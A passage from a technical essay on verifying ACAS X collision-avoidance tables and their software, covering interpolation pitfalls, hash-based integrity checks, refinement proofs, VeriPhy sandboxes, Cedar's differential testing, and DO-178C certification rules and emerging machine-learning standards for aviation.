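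Software can also mix up the order of a table's axes. MathWorks, the maker of the design tool Simulink, warns that Simulink and AUTOSAR number the axes of a table differently, so its code generator has to swap the arguments. In the ACAS X table, the vertical speeds of ownship and intruder each have 25 values over the same range, so swapping them would not cause an index error. The software would instead look up an encounter in which the two aircraft had exchanged vertical speeds. A test with both aircraft in level flight would not reveal the mistake.

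Two correct programs can also give slightly different results. AUTOSAR did not specify how its whole-number routines should round the ratio until 2013, according to the revision history in its *Specification of Fixed Point Interpolation Routines* (2014). Doing the arithmetic in a different order can also change the last digits, as it can in neural networks.

A different interpolation rule has a much larger effect. Some programs split each square cell into two triangles and interpolate within each triangle. In the earlier square cell with costs of 0 and 10 at alternate corners, multilinear interpolation gives 5 at the centre, while triangular interpolation gives 0 or 10, depending on which diagonal splits the cell. A proof about whole cells therefore has to use the same rule as the aircraft's software.

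### Tying the proof to one file

Even correct code can give wrong advisories if the table is damaged. In the hand-worked example with one step left and both aircraft at the same height, the table gives a cost of 50 for no advisory and 35 for climbing. In the usual 32-bit format, one wrong bit can turn the 50 into about 10⁻³⁷, and the software, which picks the lowest cost, would then give no advisory.

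A checksum such as CRC-32 detects every single-bit error and misses random damage about once in four billion cases. It does not protect against deliberate substitution, because an attacker can change an entry and then adjust a few other bytes until the checksum matches. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 closes this gap. It is a 256-bit number calculated from the file, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same number. Engineers could use it as follows:

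1. The team that compares the table with the proof publishes the hash of the exact file it checked, along with the results.
2. The manufacturer calculates the hash of the file it received and compares the two.
3. The equipment repeats the calculation whenever someone loads a table, and rejects a file with a different hash.
4. In operation, the equipment rechecks its memory at intervals or uses error-correcting memory, because a bit can change after loading.

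This also catches honest mistakes, such as installing run 12 of the ACAS X table with the results for run 13. A matching hash shows that the bytes are the same, but the aircraft's software may still read them in the wrong order or the wrong units. If the manufacturer compresses or rearranges the table, the hash changes, and someone has to convert the new file back and compare it with the original entry by entry.

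### From the formula to machine code

A refinement proof can rule out errors in the lookup routine. It shows that everything the code can do is something the mathematical description allows. For interpolation, the theorem would state that the code never reads outside the table and that each cost it returns is within some small η of the exact weighted average. If the code then picks advisory a, its exact cost is at most 2η above that of any alternative b:

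exact(a) ≤ code(a) + η ≤ code(b) + η ≤ exact(b) + 2η

A proof that the software never chooses an unsafe advisory would need at least this margin. Such proofs usually proceed in stages. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, for example, first proved their MDP algorithms correct as mathematical functions and then proved that efficient executable versions compute the same results.

The compiler can still introduce errors. A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source program specifies. The proof applies only to programs whose behaviour the language defines. Reading past the end of an array, as AUTOSAR's 2011 formula describes, is undefined in C, so the guarantee would not apply to a program that did this.

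Bohrer and colleagues combined these techniques in VeriPhy, which carries a dL proof all the way to machine code. Their example is a robot that must not hit an obstacle ahead. It can drive at any speed up to V and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds, so it may keep driving only if the obstacle is at least εV away. With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, that distance is 5.5 cm. VeriPhy works in five steps:

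1. The user proves the model safe in KeYmaera X.
2. KeYmaera X generates monitors for the controller and the surroundings. It combines them with a fallback action into a "sandbox" around an unverified controller, and proves that the sandbox is safe.
3. A separate checker, verified in Isabelle/HOL, checks the proof again. The sandbox proofs have around 200,000 steps, and rechecking the robot's took 6.5 seconds.
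4. Intervals of 32-bit whole numbers replace the real numbers. A comparison can now be true, false or unknown, and the sandbox uses the fallback unless the controller's choice definitely passes. Another theorem shows that whatever is true of the intervals is true of the real numbers inside them.
5. CakeML, a verified compiler, produces machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

The resulting theorem applies to the machine code itself and guarantees that the robot stays safe as long as the program reports no departure from the model. In a test on a real robot, a faulty controller switched to full speed near an obstacle. The sandbox overrode it, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from the obstacle.

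Bohrer and colleagues state what remains unproved. Their theorem depends on the correctness of the arithmetic solver, the sensor and motor drivers, and a hand translation of the proof checker from Isabelle/HOL to another prover. It also assumes that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory and that sensor readings are exact, although the robot's distance readings were off by up to 3 cm. The theorem allows the program to stop if it runs out of memory. They do not prove that each cycle finishes within 0.22 seconds, so a monitor can only report a late cycle afterwards.

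The same design would suit the monitor that Jeannin and colleagues proposed for the final advisory in ACAS X. Only the monitor, not the lookup routine, would need verified machine code. An index error or damaged table entry could then lead to a poor advisory, but not to one that fails the formula when another advisory would pass it.

However, VeriPhy's 32-bit numbers would be too small for this. The reduction to a head-on encounter involves squared distances, and the square of any distance above 46,340 ft exceeds the largest signed 32-bit number. VeriPhy would treat the result as possibly infinite and could fall back unnecessarily whenever the aircraft were far apart.

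### Testing code against a proved model

Differential testing is a less laborious alternative to a refinement proof. Engineers prove properties of a short executable model, then run both the model and the production code on a very large number of inputs and compare the outputs. A well-documented example is Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application.

In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe a model written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. They proved, for instance, that Cedar denies a request if any rule forbids it. The production code, written in Rust, is roughly ten times as long as the model. Each day, a program generates millions of random rules and requests and runs both versions on them.

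Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing found another 21. Ten of those 21 came from comparing the model with the production code, and eleven came from testing the production code directly, for instance by checking that Cedar can print a rule and read it back unchanged. Sometimes the model was wrong, as when it rejected a valid internet address that the production code accepted. A difference between the model and the code therefore does not show which one needs correcting.

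Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generator was very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed inputs that it did not produce, and three were in functions that the tests never called. One bug made a checking program run forever on certain inputs, and the team found it only because Lean requires a proof that every function finishes.

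The number of tests can also be misleading. In a typical run, 35.5% of the generated conditions were just "true" or "false", so they exercised little of the code. A new generator reduced this share to 9.7%.

The testing has since grown. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) puts it at about 100 million comparisons a night. The project releases a version only if the tests pass, according to *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026).

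Testing each of the 560 billion cells in the ACAS X grid once would take about 15 years at 100 million tests a night. But a lookup routine runs the same code in every cell, so the tests mainly have to cover each kind of position. On each axis, an input can be below the first value, on the first value, between two values, on an inner value, on the last value or above the last value. Six continuous quantities give 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations, and one night of testing could cover each about 2,000 times. Tests chosen this way would have exposed all the AUTOSAR formula errors described above, although finding the reads past the end of the table would also require a tool that monitors memory access.

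Direct proofs about production code are also becoming more practical. In 2024 Disselkoen and colleagues judged that the tools for Rust were not yet good enough. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* now describes proofs about cryptographic code exactly as its engineers wrote it. *Kani* (2026) presents a checker that verifies more than 16,000 small proof tasks for each change to Rust's standard library. A lookup routine is simpler than most cryptographic code, so a direct proof is probably feasible.

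### The rules for airborne software

US and European authorities normally assess airborne software against DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA and issued with the same text as ED-12C by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Its objectives become stricter as the consequences of a failure become more serious, up to level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must trace each requirement to code and tests. At level A, they must also show that each condition in the code can change the outcome of the decision it belongs to. A lookup routine contains few decisions, so a handful of tests that use only a tiny part of the table can meet this objective.

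DO-178C has separate rules for the table. A data file is a parameter data item if it influences the software's behaviour without changing the executable code and the developer manages it separately. The developer may verify the file and the program separately if the program handles every file of the specified structure correctly and any other file safely. To verify the file, the developer has to show that it has the specified structure and that every element has the correct value.

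The industry standard for ACAS Xa, DO-385, supplies the tables as files, the algorithms as pseudocode based on the programming language Julia, and test cases with expected results. Manufacturers write their own software from this description and run the tests. For them, a table entry is correct if it equals the one in the standard, which they can check by comparing hashes. The people who write the standard have to judge whether that entry helps prevent a collision, so comparing the table with a proof is most useful before they publish it.

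This arrangement resembles Cedar's, except that the tests are fixed. A manufacturer could add random tests by running the published algorithms alongside its own code.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests, though some tests on the actual processor remain compulsory. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the safe-region theorem clearly meets this condition. The method must never report a false property as true, so someone would have to justify relying on Mathematica's arithmetic. The developer must also justify every assumption, which would be the hardest condition to meet because the basic theorem assumes an intruder that never changes its vertical speed.

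A companion document, DO-330, covers tools. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. For level A software, a tool that produces part of the airborne software must meet the strictest of five qualification levels. A tool that can only miss errors must meet the lowest, or the second lowest if developers also use its results to justify leaving out other work. An optimiser that computes a table would need the strictest level, while the program that compares the table with the proof would need one of the two lowest. Checking the optimiser's answer, for example with a certificate, therefore also has a regulatory benefit, because the optimiser itself would then not need qualification.

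There is no public record of a regulator accepting a comparison between a table and a proof as certification evidence. The FAA sponsored the comparison by Jeannin and colleagues, but the developers used it as design evidence, changing ACAS X in response. An applicant for equipment approval has to show that its product conforms to the standard. As of September 2023, nobody had applied for approval of ACAS Xa equipment in the United States, so regulators had had little occasion to decide how much weight to give a proof about the table.

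### Guidance on machine-learned components

Rules for neural networks are less settled. Developers following DO-178C are expected to trace code to requirements, but an individual weight in a network has no requirement of its own. EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards body for vehicles and aircraft, have been working on this problem since 2019. Their joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will cover the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning.

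SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard, but the page of the responsible working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The group also plans a separate analysis, due in June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error.

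European regulation is at a similar stage. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

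EASA also publishes concept papers with more technical guidance. A proposed third issue, released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). EASA already applies the earlier papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a design that the ordinary rules do not cover.

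The original ACAS X table would probably remain outside the machine-learning standard, because dynamic programming computes it from a stated model, without training examples. The networks that compress the ACAS Xu tables are trained on examples, so the standard would cover them. A hybrid of network and table would probably have to satisfy both the machine-learning standard and the rules for the table.
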